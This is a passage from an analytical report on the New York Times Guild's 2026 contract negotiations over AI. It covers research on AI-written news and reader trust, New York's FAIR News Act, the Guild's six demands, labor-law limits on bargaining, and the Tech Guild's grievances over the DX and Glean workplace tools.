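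The count is also too low in some respects, because Pangram misses some AI text disguised with a humanizer and can't detect AI used for research or brainstorming. The audit is good evidence that AI-generated text is common in American newspapers and much less common at the Times, but it doesn't show how much of that text readers would mind.

### How seldom newspapers tell readers

Russell and colleagues then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use and found it in only seven. They also searched the newspapers' websites for AI policies. Twelve newspapers allowed some AI use, two banned it, and 186 had no public policy.

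This is strong evidence about newspapers in general, even if some of the 193 articles without a notice didn't need one because AI had only corrected their grammar. But the sample has only one article per newspaper, so it can't show how often the Times fails to disclose AI use. The Times, unlike most of these papers, has also published principles and a general page about AI for readers. The Guild's charge that the Times "often" doesn't disclose AI use is plausible given the industry's habits, but unproven.

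The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 percent of the AI-labeled articles and 5 percent of the others. The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. AI may not explain the whole difference, because the flagged articles came disproportionately from small papers, which tend to have fewer editors. Even so, readers would have had good reason to trust the flagged articles less.

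### What an AI label does to trust

Most readers don't have an AI detector, and few can recognize AI-generated text without practice, so researchers usually test trust by showing some people news with an AI label and others the same news without it. Any difference in trust between the groups comes from the label.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two online experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines. People thought headlines labeled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a person or a program had written them. The label lowered perceived accuracy about a third as much as labeling a headline "false" did. Participants seemed to trust the labeled headlines less because they assumed AI had written them with no human supervision. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) repeats this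 explanation in its review of such experiments.

For a 2025 article, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed nearly 1,500 Americans news articles that AI had actually generated. People who saw the articles labeled as AI-generated trusted the news less, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, and the Times's subscribers probably include many such people. But the effect largely disappeared when the articles listed their sources.

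The effect of an AI label also depends on the article's subject. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people reading the news, cites earlier research which found that labels affected trust in political news more than trust in lifestyle or entertainment news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes an experiment in which a label made people less willing to share political articles but not others. An AI notice on a report about Canada's parliament might therefore reduce trust in the Times more than one on a recipe would.

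The evidence so far suggests that a fuller explanation of AI use reduces readers' trust, even though it could correct the assumption that nobody supervised the AI. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, discusses a controlled experiment with 34 news readers. A detailed notice covering human oversight, editorial responsibility and how to report errors reduced their trust, but a one-line notice did not. However, the one-line notice led people to look through the article for signs of AI.

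Thirty-four people are too few to rule out a small effect from the one-line notice, so the result doesn't contradict the larger experiments in which short labels reduced trust. The harm from detailed notices also needs a larger test. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* cites a finding that detailed labels also made people less willing to subscribe, but that finding may come from the same 34-person experiment.

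If the result holds up, it is a particular problem for the Times, because the explanation it promises readers for "substantial use" of AI is close to the kind of notice that lowered readers' trust. A list of sources may work better because it helps readers judge the facts for themselves, while a paragraph about oversight mainly draws their attention to the AI. This is only a guess, since none of these experiments seems to have compared the two directly.

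The readers in Prajod's account wanted newspapers to disclose their use of AI. They suggested details that appear only on request, a graphic showing how much of an article came from AI, signals for a whole publication, and labels for articles made without AI. Prajod concludes that the notices need better design. But a graphic of AI's share would be hard to produce honestly for an article like Gilgan's, because five detectors disagreed about it and Gilgan said AI had influenced its structure as well as its wording.

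These experiments support the letter's claim only in part. The people who saw no label were often reading AI-generated text too, and they trusted it more than the people who were told. So AI-generated text lowers trust in a newspaper when readers learn about it or notice something wrong with it, rather than "whenever" it appears, as the signers wrote. The experiments also measure reactions to a few headlines or articles, whereas a subscriber may have read the Times for 20 years. One label might barely affect her opinion of the paper, but seeing one every morning might change it a lot.

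### What readers tell pollsters

Surveys show much stronger objections than the experiments do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the latest large survey, covers nine countries, including the United States. On average, 12 percent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19 percent with news made by AI under some human oversight, according to Abu-Fadel's summary, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). The 12 percent figure has not changed since 2024, as Coats noted in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (2026).

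Only 62 percent of respondents to the institute's 2025 survey were comfortable with entirely human-made news, according to *What the public wants*, a summary on the trade site journalism.co.uk. Comfort with AI-made news was therefore about 50 percentage points lower that year, a very large gap but smaller than one would assume from the 12 percent alone.

Familiarity with AI has not made people much more willing to let it write their news. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, wrote in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that the share of people who use AI to get news rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2026 in the six countries the institute surveyed in both years. Across all nine countries, 72 percent of people who used AI for news trusted its answers. They are a self-selected minority, so this doesn't mean that most people would trust a chatbot, but it suggests that some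 readers accept AI-generated news when they have asked for it. The Times's search summaries are closer to that situation than Preston's review was, because a visitor who types in a question expects a machine to respond.

Discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion, which gives some public support to Kavanagh's argument that a review is one person's response to a book. Pangram also flagged more text in commentary and opinion than in any other part of the newspaper at all three national papers.

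Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 56 percent of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it, and 76 percent thought it important to be able to tell. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and a question about news "made entirely by AI" brings to mind something much worse than a paragraph tightened by AI. Still, the survey results are consistent with those of the experiments.

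### Why a publisher might keep quiet

These results are awkward for both sides in the contract talks. The Guild wants the paper to disclose AI use more clearly, but labels lowered trust in the experiments. Management says it wants to protect readers' trust, and the easiest way to do that in the short run may be not to disclose AI use.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a newspaper loses the trust of 2 in every 100 readers if it labels its AI use, and of 20 in every 100 if it hides that use and is found out. If the chance of being found out is 5 percent, hiding loses the trust of 1 reader in 100 on average, half as many as labeling. Labeling loses the trust of fewer readers only if that chance is above 10 percent.

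The argument depends on exposure damaging trust more than an honest label does, and some evidence supports this. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments on how people react to those who use AI at work, including managers, professors and analysts. People who admitted using AI lost trust in every setting, but in the final experiment they lost less than people whose AI use someone else revealed. The experiments did not study newspaper readers, whose relationship with a critic may differ from students' relationship with a professor. The experiments with news labels described above do not measure what happens when readers find out afterward. Times readers found out that way several times in 2026, but there is no public measure of their trust before and after.

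The other unknown is the chance of exposure. Preston was caught only because a reader remembered Kent's review. But good detectors are now cheap and easy for readers to use, and they can scan a newspaper's old articles as well as its new ones. Even if a publisher hides its AI use from readers today, they could have tools that detect it in five years.

The calculation leaves out whether the newspaper deserves the trust it keeps. If readers would trust an article less on learning how it was made, a publisher that conceals this is relying on their ignorance. Management could answer that some trust is lost because readers mistakenly take "AI" on a label to mean that no person was involved. That is a better reason to improve the label than to omit it, since readers who get no information can't form a more accurate view.

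The Guild could reasonably reply that if every label lowers readers' trust, managers will use AI-generated text only where it is worth that loss, and readers will see less of it. The union would presumably welcome that, since such text could replace its members' work. However, some of the lost trust would be trust in those members, because their names appear on the labeled articles.

This gives some support to a binding rule, since a publisher with only a guideline could quietly narrow its promise once labels proved damaging. But the experiments also support part of Lacey's objection, because nobody yet knows which label works best, and a contract that fixed the exact wording for three years could keep a bad one in place. The Guild could meet this objection by bargaining over when the paper must tell readers about AI use and leaving the form of the notice to editors.

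### New York's labeling bill

A law would go further than a contract because it would apply to every newspaper. A label might also do less damage if competitors had to use it too. New York's legislature has passed such a bill, the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act. The NewsGuild was among the unions that endorsed it, according to TheWrap's *WGA, SAG-AFTRA, NewsGuild and DGA Endorse New York State Legislation*. The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 on 4 June 2026, and the Assembly passed it 130 to 1 the next day, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025).

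Under the final version of New York's FAIR News Act, news organizations must label content that AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Earlier versions also required human oversight, protected confidential sources and made companies tell staff about new AI tools, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. Legislators dropped those provisions, so a union that wanted them would have to win them in bargaining.

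"Substantially" has the same weakness as "substantial use" in the Times's principles, and the bill also has a large exception. Content eligible for copyright registration needs no label, as The Post-Journal reported in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). American copyright protects only what people create, but an article with enough human writing is eligible even if AI supplied other passages. Preston's review would almost certainly have been exempt if he wrote most of it, and so would Gilgan's essay. The labeling rule is more likely to cover the AI search summaries that the Times tested, if they count as news content. Legislators warned in the original bill's findings, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, that AI plagiarizes by drawing on other people's work without credit. That happened in Preston's review, which the version they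 passed would probably have exempted.

The bill then went to Governor Kathy Hochul, who does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by early December 2026. She acts on bills in batches, and a batch of 61 in November included her first vetoes of the year, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. One of those vetoes, on 20 November, is a discouraging sign for supporters of the FAIR News Act. It blocked a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Hochul objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach", covered artistic work as well as factual claims, and might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower, since it covers only news and exempts most work with a human author. But it would make newspapers print certain material,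 which American courts have been especially reluctant to let governments do.

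## The AI clauses the Guild proposed and management's answers

The Guild asked the *Times* for a disclosure rule of its own in January 2026, nearly five months before New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act. CWA News' *With The Focus On Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026) reports that bargaining opened in the middle of that month. The union presented its AI proposal in the first session.

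### Six demands

No full text of the proposal seems to be public. TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks* reported that it would add an AI section to the contract, with rules on disclosure and bylines and a fund for staff. Aronow and others described more demands over the next few months, and some of those may not have been in the January draft. These were the six main demands, with management's known responses up to the end of April:

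| The Guild's proposal | Management's answer |
|---|---|
| Tell readers about AI use in articles | Struck it out at first; no sign of acceptance since |
| Let reporters remove their bylines over AI use | Struck it out at first; no sign of acceptance since |
| Require human oversight of any AI use | Struck it out or altered it on 27 April |
| Protect staff from AI in performance reviews | Offered terms of its own by the end of April |
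| Make no digital replicas of staff without consent | Agreed in late February, in its own wording |
| Share 25% of net AI licensing revenue with staff | Struck it out |

Aronow described the disclosure clause to NewsGuild in two ways. He said the Guild wants the paper to disclose how it uses AI "in the reporting process", and also that the paper should tell readers if a tool generated text. Only the broader version would require a notice on an article that began with an AI search of the Epstein files. The narrower one would place little burden on management as long as the Times keeps AI-generated text out of its articles.

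Accounts of the byline clause differ too. TheWrap reported that staff could remove their names if the Times didn't disclose its use of AI, while CJR reported that they could do so if the paper used AI in a piece without the reporter's knowledge. If an editor condensed an article with Echo, the paper's summarizing tool, and told readers but not the reporter, the reporter could remove her byline only under CJR's version. Either version would be easy to use, because she could act on the day of publication instead of waiting months for an arbitrator. But readers couldn't tell from a missing byline that AI was the reason.

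The two sides are close on digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face, voice or likeness. Aronow didn't want the company to make "an AI-generated robot Isaac" that gives sudoku tips. Axios reported that Lacey and Ryan told members in late February that management had offered not to replicate a member's image, voice or likeness without consent. Relying on consent is the weak point, because a new hire whose boss asks to clone her voice for audio articles may not feel free to refuse. It is also unclear whether the offer protects people who refuse.

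The wording of management's offer on performance reviews isn't public either. The Guild has some reason to want precise language. The NewsGuild of New York says the Tech Guild, a sister unit, filed grievances in May accusing the company of using AI to monitor Tech Guild members' work.

### From the February offer to the September gala

In the second session, management struck out every line of the Guild's AI proposal and replaced it with language from the Tech Guild's contract that would create a committee to discuss generative AI.

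On a Wednesday in February, management offered to accept the Guild's proposal on accommodations for disabled employees if the Guild accepted the one-paragraph proposal for an AI committee. The Guild told its members that management was "holding disability accommodations hostage". The Times replied that the union itself had proposed copying the disability language from another unit's contract, and that "the same logic applies to both proposals".

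A union can reasonably want one clause of a sister unit's contract and not another, though the Times had a fair debating point. Tech Guild members had told Aronow's committee that the AI clause did too little without strict enforcement and a requirement for the union's agreement. The Times Guild already had an AI committee, which Aronow co-chaired. Management's offer to write it into the contract would have made the committee harder to abolish but otherwise given the staff nothing new.

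The Guild then sent back nearly all of its original proposal and added a version of the committee language. Management struck out most of it again and, according to Aronow, inserted a waiver, though its negotiators "would not admit it was a waiver". In labor law, a waiver is a clause in which a union gives up its right to bargain over a subject while the contract lasts.

Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether he was right, but an older case shows what could have been at stake. In 1970 and 1973, the publisher of the *Pottstown Mercury*, a newspaper near Philadelphia, sought a clause allowing him to "make or change rules, policies, or practices" that the contract did not specifically cover, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980). If the Times wanted a similar clause for AI, the Guild would have been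 worse off with an AI section than without one, because management might no longer have had to bargain before using AI to change working conditions.

Lacey and Ryan's note in late February also said that the company's use of AI "would be informed by" its current guidelines. That promise would leave an arbitrator almost nothing to enforce, because managers could read the guidelines, do something else, and still say the guidelines had informed their decision.

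By 7 April, the day of the Guild's letter, management had reached a tentative agreement on disability accommodations without getting its AI paragraph in return. Aronow told CJR that on 27 April management struck out or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals. He accused it of treating the idea of putting AI protections in a contract with "scorn and disdain". Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, responded that the company favors safeguards and already has "industry-leading protections".

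In the last week of May, more than 500 employees emailed management, and others protested silently while the chief executive spoke at an all-hands meeting, Labrie reported. The rally outside the headquarters followed. The Guild also filed an unfair labor practice charge after "Fair Contract Now" signs disappeared from desks, according to Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*. A Times insider said the cleaning crew was responsible for the signs' disappearance.

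Each side accused the other of stalling. Raoul Anchondo, an editor on the Guild's bargaining committee, told Labrie that near-weekly sessions had produced little and that management's offer of 3 percent a year amounted to a pay cut because costs such as housing had risen. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that the Guild had not responded to the company's wage proposals in 225 days. On AI, management seems to have moved further than the Guild by then, though it had further to move because it had started by rejecting everything. Management had added terms on replicas and performance reviews, while the Guild had mostly added a committee that management wanted.

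Katz (2026) reports in *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested* that the Guild parked a truck with a digital billboard near the anniversary gala on 17 September. Members said a police officer had warned them that they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area. The union protested to executives on 22 September and accused management of trying to "silence" its members, according to Katz. AI and health care costs were still in dispute later that week, according to Phillips (2026) in *Picket Sign of the Week*. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December, more than nine months after the old contract expired.

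### Whether a three-year contract can keep up with AI

Lacey told NewsGuild in March that it would be "imprudent" to focus on adding AI restrictions to a contract when the technology and its uses change so quickly. Tyson Evans, an executive at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, made the same argument to CJR, saying it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up", so publishers should hesitate to commit themselves for several years. ProPublica's staff struck for a day in April, partly over AI.

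The argument is stronger than either of them made it sound, because most contract terms stay in force after the contract expires. If the next talks last as long as those that ended in 2023, an AI clause in a three-year contract signed in 2026 could still apply in 2031. Chatbots can change a lot in five years, so a publisher might be nervous about agreeing to such a clause.

The Guild replies that a promise offers little protection if management can withdraw it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Jim Luttrell, the Guild's unit chair, told Fox News that management largely agrees on what the protections should be but doesn't want to "put it in a contract".

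In April, management resisted adding a human oversight clause to the contract, although the rule was already in its public principles, because it thought evolving technology required flexibility. By August it was testing search summaries that no editor had approved. A contractual rule might have stopped that test, or at least sent the two sides to arbitration over whether the rule covered search pages. Management can argue that it needed the freedom to run such experiments, and the Guild can argue that the clause was meant to prevent them.

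Management's offer on digital replicas is harder to reconcile with its argument, since that offer is an AI restriction in a multi-year contract. Management evidently thinks some rules will last. A ban on replicas without consent doesn't depend on how the software works, and neither does a reporter's right to take her name off an article. But a clause that lists approved tools or fixes the wording of a notice to readers could be out of date within a year.

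Human oversight falls somewhere between. An editor can read one AI summary per article, but if the Times produced a different summary for each subscriber in 2029, nobody could read them all. A clause could instead require editors to test samples, though few people would have thought to write that in 2023.

Other publishers have been willing to sign AI terms that last several years. The same New York union won what it calls strong AI guardrails in a three-year contract at *TIME* (NewsGuild of New York, *NewsGuild of NY-represented journalists at TIME win new contract*, 2026). *The Seattle Times* agreed in its own talks that AI will not interview sources or write stories (Kaste, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*, 2026). These commitments weaken the claim that no sensible publisher could make them, but they are too recent to show whether either publisher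 will regret them.

### Notice periods, reopening clauses and minimum standards

The simplest compromise between a contract with fixed AI rules and one with none is a notice period, under which management could change its rules after giving the Guild, say, 60 days' warning.

This would preserve nearly all of management's flexibility and protect staff mainly from surprises. The Guild could object during the 60 days, but management could still go ahead afterward. Several unions at McClatchy newspapers already have clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes, and they have filed grievances accusing the company of violating those clauses with its AI rewriting tool. Even if the unions win, the company may consult them properly and then keep using the tool.

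A reopening clause would go further by letting either side demand new talks on the AI section at a set time, such as once a year, while the rest of the contract stayed in place. For example, if word processors began rewriting phrases unasked, management could propose dropping the requirement to notify readers of such changes.

The hard part is deciding what happens if the Guild refuses. If the old clause stays in force, management gains little more than a meeting. If the clause lapses, the Guild wins only one year of protection, and management can wait it out. The contract could instead have an arbitrator pick one side's final offer, which would encourage both to be reasonable, but a publisher would hate to let an outsider choose the paper's rules for talking to its readers. The two sides would also have to decide whether the Guild could strike over the reopened section. Without that right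 or an arbitrator, the Guild would have little leverage.

The current guidelines could also become a minimum, which management could clarify or tighten at any time but could weaken only with the Guild's consent. This fits the company's position well, because it says its protections are already among the best in the industry and would only have to promise not to make them worse. The two sides would still disagree about what counts as weakening. For example, the Times has warned staff not to put confidential source material into AI tools, but it has also built tools for leaked files. The Guild might see another such tool as an exception to the rule, while management might see it as the safe way to follow the rule.

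A minimum standard for disclosure and oversight, with a clause reopening it to negotiation each year, looks like the most workable compromise. Management could fix bad wording quickly but couldn't quietly drop the promise. The published accounts of the talks don't mention either side proposing this.

### A quarter of the AI licensing income

The Guild's demand for money depends on a fairly new source of income. In May 2025 the Times announced its first AI licensing deal, a multiyear agreement that lets Amazon train AI models on Times articles and show summaries and excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, according to *Amazon to pay New York Times at least $20 million a year*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima.

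The Guild wanted 25 percent of net revenue from such deals, meaning revenue after costs. What counts as a cost could matter a great deal. Sulzberger, in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech he gave in June 2026, said that the paper's copyright litigation over AI had lasted two and a half years and cost more than $20 million, or about $8 million a year. Dividing the fund equally among the Guild's 1,500 members gives these rough results, with and without those legal costs:

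| | Amazon pays $20 million | Amazon pays $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, nothing deducted | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| Each member's share | $3,333 | $4,167 |
| Fund, after $8 million in legal costs | $3 million | $4.25 million |
| Each member's share | $2,000 | $2,833 |

Management could argue that suing companies that take articles for free persuades others to pay. The Guild could answer that Amazon isn't a defendant in those suits. The contract would need to define "net" carefully, or an arbitrator would have to define it.

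Either way, the amounts are meaningful for employees but small for the company. Management's 3 percent offer would give someone earning $100,000 an extra $3,000 in the first year, similar to a share of the fund. But raises compound, and the fund would shrink or disappear if Amazon didn't renew. The larger fund of $6.25 million would be about 1.5 percent of the Times's profit last year, which Labrie reports was more than $431 million. Management may be more worried about future deals, since the same 25 percent would apply to them.

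Aronow argues for the fund by pointing to syndication, the sale of articles to other publications. If the Times licenses one of his articles in Brazil, he gets a percentage under the existing contract. "But now if they license the entire corpus of work, we get nothing," he told NewsGuild. Lacey replied that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry, that their pay already rewards their contributions, and that the business "has long relied on licensing deals". The last point supports Aronow's argument, because writers evidently received a share of the paper's older licensing deals.

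In practice, though, the Times knows whom to pay when a Brazilian newspaper picks an article, but Amazon gets everything, and nobody can reliably trace what a model learned to one reporter. A common fund would avoid that problem, but it would pay people for work they didn't do. Sulzberger counted 20 million works in the paper's 175 years, and former employees, freelancers and staff of The Athletic produced many of them. If only Guild members shared the fund, none of those contributors would receive anything.

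Sulzberger complained in the same speech that very little AI investment goes to "the people and companies creating the data". His employees could make a similar complaint to him, although the Times pays its journalists a salary and he accuses the AI companies of paying nothing. He and Aronow both assume that a valuable new use of old work deserves a new payment.

The French daily *Le Monde* has already agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI deals, including one with OpenAI. French law helped them, because it entitles journalists to a share of what publishers earn when online services reuse their articles. American journalists have no such right, since employers normally own the copyright in their employees' work, so the Guild can get a share only by bargaining for it.

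The fund would not make articles more honest or standards clearer. It may also be the easiest of the six demands to trade away, because management could give staff the same money through higher wages.

### Existing job protections and the art-production cuts

The Guild did not ask for a new clause against replacing people with AI, although other units of its parent union have won one. It is relying on the old contract's automation and subcontracting terms. Aronow told NewsGuild that those terms are why many people on the sports desk kept jobs after the Times handed its sports coverage to The Athletic. A Times insider told Fox News that everyone affected received a new job offer and nobody lost a job, which is consistent with Aronow's account but gives the company more of the credit.

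The Guild blamed the photo software Claro for the loss of 9 of 16 jobs in the art-production department, whose staff worked on every editorial image in the print newspaper. The Times decided on the cuts in the spring of 2024 and offered voluntary buyouts on 30 May, TheWrap reported.

The Times denied that the cuts had anything to do with its AI efforts, but that does not rule out software replacing people. Its spokesman, Charlie Stadtlander, said the paper wanted to make toning and color correction more efficient, partly by using existing tools more. TheWrap noted that the Times did not deny a link to Claro. According to the Guild, a senior editor had called Claro the industry standard. The two sides seem to have mostly agreed that software would do more of the work. The art staff already used Claro, but only as an option, and the Guild thought it wasn't good enough to do more.

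A clause on automation in general would cover Claro whether or not it counts as AI. A narrower clause might not. The News Media Guild's *Summary of Changes Technology Unit* (2024) describes a contract for technical support staff that bars the employer from using generative AI to enable layoffs or eliminate positions. That sounds stronger than anything the Times Guild has described, but it might not have saved the art jobs, because software that corrects the color of a photograph isn't necessarily generative.

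Buyouts are a bigger gap in the protections Aronow described, which are against layoffs, because people who accept a buyout leave voluntarily. The Times could use new software to shrink a department without laying anybody off. It is unclear how many of the nine accepted buyouts, or whether the Guild could have challenged the cuts under the contract. Anyone who left would have been better off than if they had been laid off without pay, but the Guild would still have had fewer jobs to represent.

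### Whether a publisher must bargain over editorial standards

American labor law requires employers to bargain over "mandatory" subjects, such as wages and hours. Most other lawful subjects are "permissive." Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* explains that either side may raise a permissive subject, but the other may decline to discuss it, and a party that insists on one to the point of deadlock breaks the law even if it acts in good faith. If disclosure to readers is a permissive subject, management could ignore the proposal, and the Guild could not lawfully hold up the contract over it.

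The leading dispute over newspaper ethics rules involved the Pottstown Mercury. In April 1974 its publisher posted a code of ethics that banned gifts and free tickets and restricted second jobs, political activity and community service. He cited Watergate as a reason for setting standards, which he considered "management's prerogative". Employees who broke the code faced discipline. The local newspaper guild asked to bargain over the code, but he refused.

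In 1977 the National Labor Relations Board held that the publisher could write the ethical rules alone but had to bargain over the penalties. The D.C. Circuit rejected that compromise in 1980 because it said a rule and its penalty belong together. The court agreed that editorial integrity "lies at the core of publishing control", and compared a newspaper's credibility to a manufacturer's machinery. But it said the law presumes that rules affecting working conditions are open to bargaining, and it sent the case back.

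In *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a newspaper may impose an ethics rule without bargaining if the rule protects the core purposes of the enterprise, is narrowly tailored, isn't vague or ambiguous, and applies only to the employees it needs to cover.

The board ordered the Mercury to withdraw its entire code, 13 years after the publisher had posted it, but left him free to write a narrower one. The code covered maintenance workers as well as reporters, and some of its provisions conflicted. One said there was no excuse for inaccuracies, while another required prompt correction of errors, so an employee who admitted a mistake could be fired for making it.

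Lawyers sometimes remember the case as a victory for publishers. The law firm Frantz Ward summarized it in *Health of patients not "core" to mission of hospital according to NLRB* (2011) as holding that a newspaper did not have to bargain over its ethics policy. That summary describes the case's principle better than its result. The board has also been reluctant to extend the principle, and declined to apply it to a Seattle hospital that required unvaccinated nurses to wear masks or take antiviral drugs.

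The test gives Times management a good deal of room. A rule that reporters may not have AI draft their articles is clear, limited to people who write, and closely tied to the paper's credibility, so management could probably impose it without the Guild's consent. Management may have less room to enforce its public principles. The board said vagueness is tolerable when an employer wants "merely to announce its own goals", but not when it can fire people for falling short of them. If the Times disciplined a reporter for failing to disclose "substantial use" of AI, the Guild, whose letter complained of vagueness, could argue that the rule was too vague to impose without bargaining.

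Most of the Guild's proposals raise a different question, because they would restrict the company instead of its employees. Management very likely has to bargain over performance reviews and a share of licensing income, which is a form of pay. It probably also has to bargain over replicas and bylines, since they involve an employee's name and face. Whether it has to bargain over disclosure and human oversight is much less certain, because they are close to the editorial control the court wanted to protect.

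Buying AI tools may also be largely management's decision. The 1980 opinion adopted Justice Potter Stewart's view in a 1964 Supreme Court case that employers need not bargain over a decision to invest in labor-saving machinery, even when it threatens jobs. Employers may still have to bargain over the decision's effects, such as who leaves and on what terms.

A later case makes the Guild's position more awkward. In 2006 employees of the *Santa Barbara News-Press* in California voted for a union, and one told an interviewer they needed a contract guaranteeing that "journalistic integrity is returned to this newsroom". The paper later fired several reporters, and the National Labor Relations Board found it had broken the law. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit overturned that ruling. It saw the employees' campaign as largely an attempt to take editorial control from the publisher, and labor law doesn't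 protect such attempts.

That case was about firings, so it doesn't settle what the Times has to bargain over. But it suggests that the Guild's best argument to the public, that it is defending honest journalism, may be weak in court. A court is more likely to support a union that defends its members' working conditions, so the Guild would do better there to present disclosure as protection for reporters whose names appear on the articles.

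A publisher can also agree to such terms when it has no legal duty to discuss them. Forbes did so in a first contract that includes what the NewsGuild of New York's *NYGuild-represented Forbes journalists win first contract* (2026) calls strong protections for editorial integrity. Since the Times has been bargaining over AI, the legal question may not become important unless the talks reach an impasse or management disciplines someone under the guidelines.

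## Two AI clauses in force: the Times Tech Guild's and Politico's

In early 2026, management offered the Times Guild the AI clause already in force for the Tech Guild, whose experience gives some idea of how the clause works. Politico, the political news company, agreed to a stronger clause in 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken it.

### A committee to discuss AI

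The Tech Guild has around 700 members. Its first contract, agreed in December 2024, lasts three years, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NY NEWSGUILD, NY TIMES REACH TENTATIVE DEAL ON HISTORIC FIRST TECH CONTRACT* (2024). The contract's AI clause creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence" and requires it to meet twice a year if the Guild asks, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

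The published wording gives the committee no other power. If it meets in January and management introduces a code-writing program in February, the union might have to wait until July to raise objections at a meeting. Its members could then ask what the program does with their work, but the clause doesn't seem to oblige managers to answer, let alone withdraw the program.

The clause still has some value. Engineers often know about a tool's flaws before their managers do, and a regular meeting gives them a place to report those flaws. The clause also won't go out of date, since the meetings can cover any technology. But Tech Guild members had told Aronow that it did too little, and by May 2026 their union was relying on other parts of the contract.

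### What DX and Glean record

The union objects to management's use of two programs, DX and Glean, which Sato described in the Verge article *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*. DX, a productivity tool for engineering teams, records employees' output, their efficiency and how much they use generative AI. Ben Harnett, a *Times* software engineer who chairs the unit's generative AI committee, told Sato that management had presented DX as a way to improve developers' working lives and measure the company as a whole. He said managers began applying the figures to individuals over the following months.

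One figure is the number of pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Harnett said people in disciplinary meetings were told that they made only one a week and that this was 25 percent below the industry standard. He called the result "a de facto quota".

The number is easy to misread. An engineer who spends a week tracing a rare crash may submit one pull request that changes two lines, while a colleague submits five that fix spelling mistakes on the website. Harnett compared the practice to setting reporters a quota of stories, which is fair, since an investigative reporter may publish only a few articles a year. Management could answer that every employer looks at output somehow, and that a low figure is a good reason to ask an employee what she has been working on, but it is a much worse reason to discipline her before she answers.

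Glean, the AI assistant that management has also promoted in the newsroom, searches the company's wikis, code documents, Google Docs and emails and answers employees' questions about them. Harnett worries that a manager could ask it about him and use his unfinished drafts and comments on colleagues' documents as evidence about his performance. He also said that Glean makes things up, so the manager might get a false account of his work.

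The Tech Guild suspects that managers have also used Glean to write disciplinary notices. Its reported evidence is the style and format of recent notices. Tuch relied on roughly the same kind of evidence against Gilgan's "Modern Love" essay, and it is no stronger here. The Times could clear this up by explaining how managers wrote the notices, but it did not answer Sato's specific questions about either program.

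The answer matters to journalists. If a manager can ask Glean about an engineer's work, an editor might be able to ask it how many articles a reporter has started and abandoned.

### The grievances and the labor charge

In late May 2026 the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances for the Tech Guild, accusing management of using AI programs to monitor members' performance and of failing to notify the union. Sato reported that the union believes this broke several parts of the contract, including terms on privacy and monitoring, job descriptions, and notifying and bargaining with employees.

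The committee clause is not among the terms she lists. It covers only generative AI, and a program can count pull requests without using any AI. Terms on monitoring presumably apply to DX whatever technology it uses. According to The Verge (2024), the contract also has "just cause" protections, which generally require management to have a good reason for disciplining someone. An engineer could use them to challenge a penalty based on a misleading DX figure without first proving that DX is AI. General terms like these may therefore be the Tech Guild's most useful protections against AI.

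The unfair labor practice charge concerns information requests the union made on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May. The union asked how the company uses and has used AI, what further uses it plans or is considering, and how all this affects employees and their work. The Times refused to respond, according to the NewsGuild of New York, which filed a separate charge for the Times Guild over that guild's own requests.

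A Times spokesperson told Fox News that the company disagreed with the union's characterizations in the grievance and would respond through its "normal contractual process". It would answer the request for information "in due course", as it had answered more than 80 others from the Guild in recent years. Calling this a delay, rather than a refusal as the union does, may not help the company much, because an unreasonable delay can also break labor law, and the first request was two months old. But the request was also very broad. Times staff use AI so widely that the company would struggle to list every past use, and "contemplated" uses could include any idea a manager mentioned in a meeting.

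Neither side appears to have announced an outcome by early December. The dispute has already made it fairly clear that the committee was a poor source of information. The union asked three times in writing how the company was using AI, which it probably would not have needed to do if it had learned this at the committee's meetings.

### Politico's two tools

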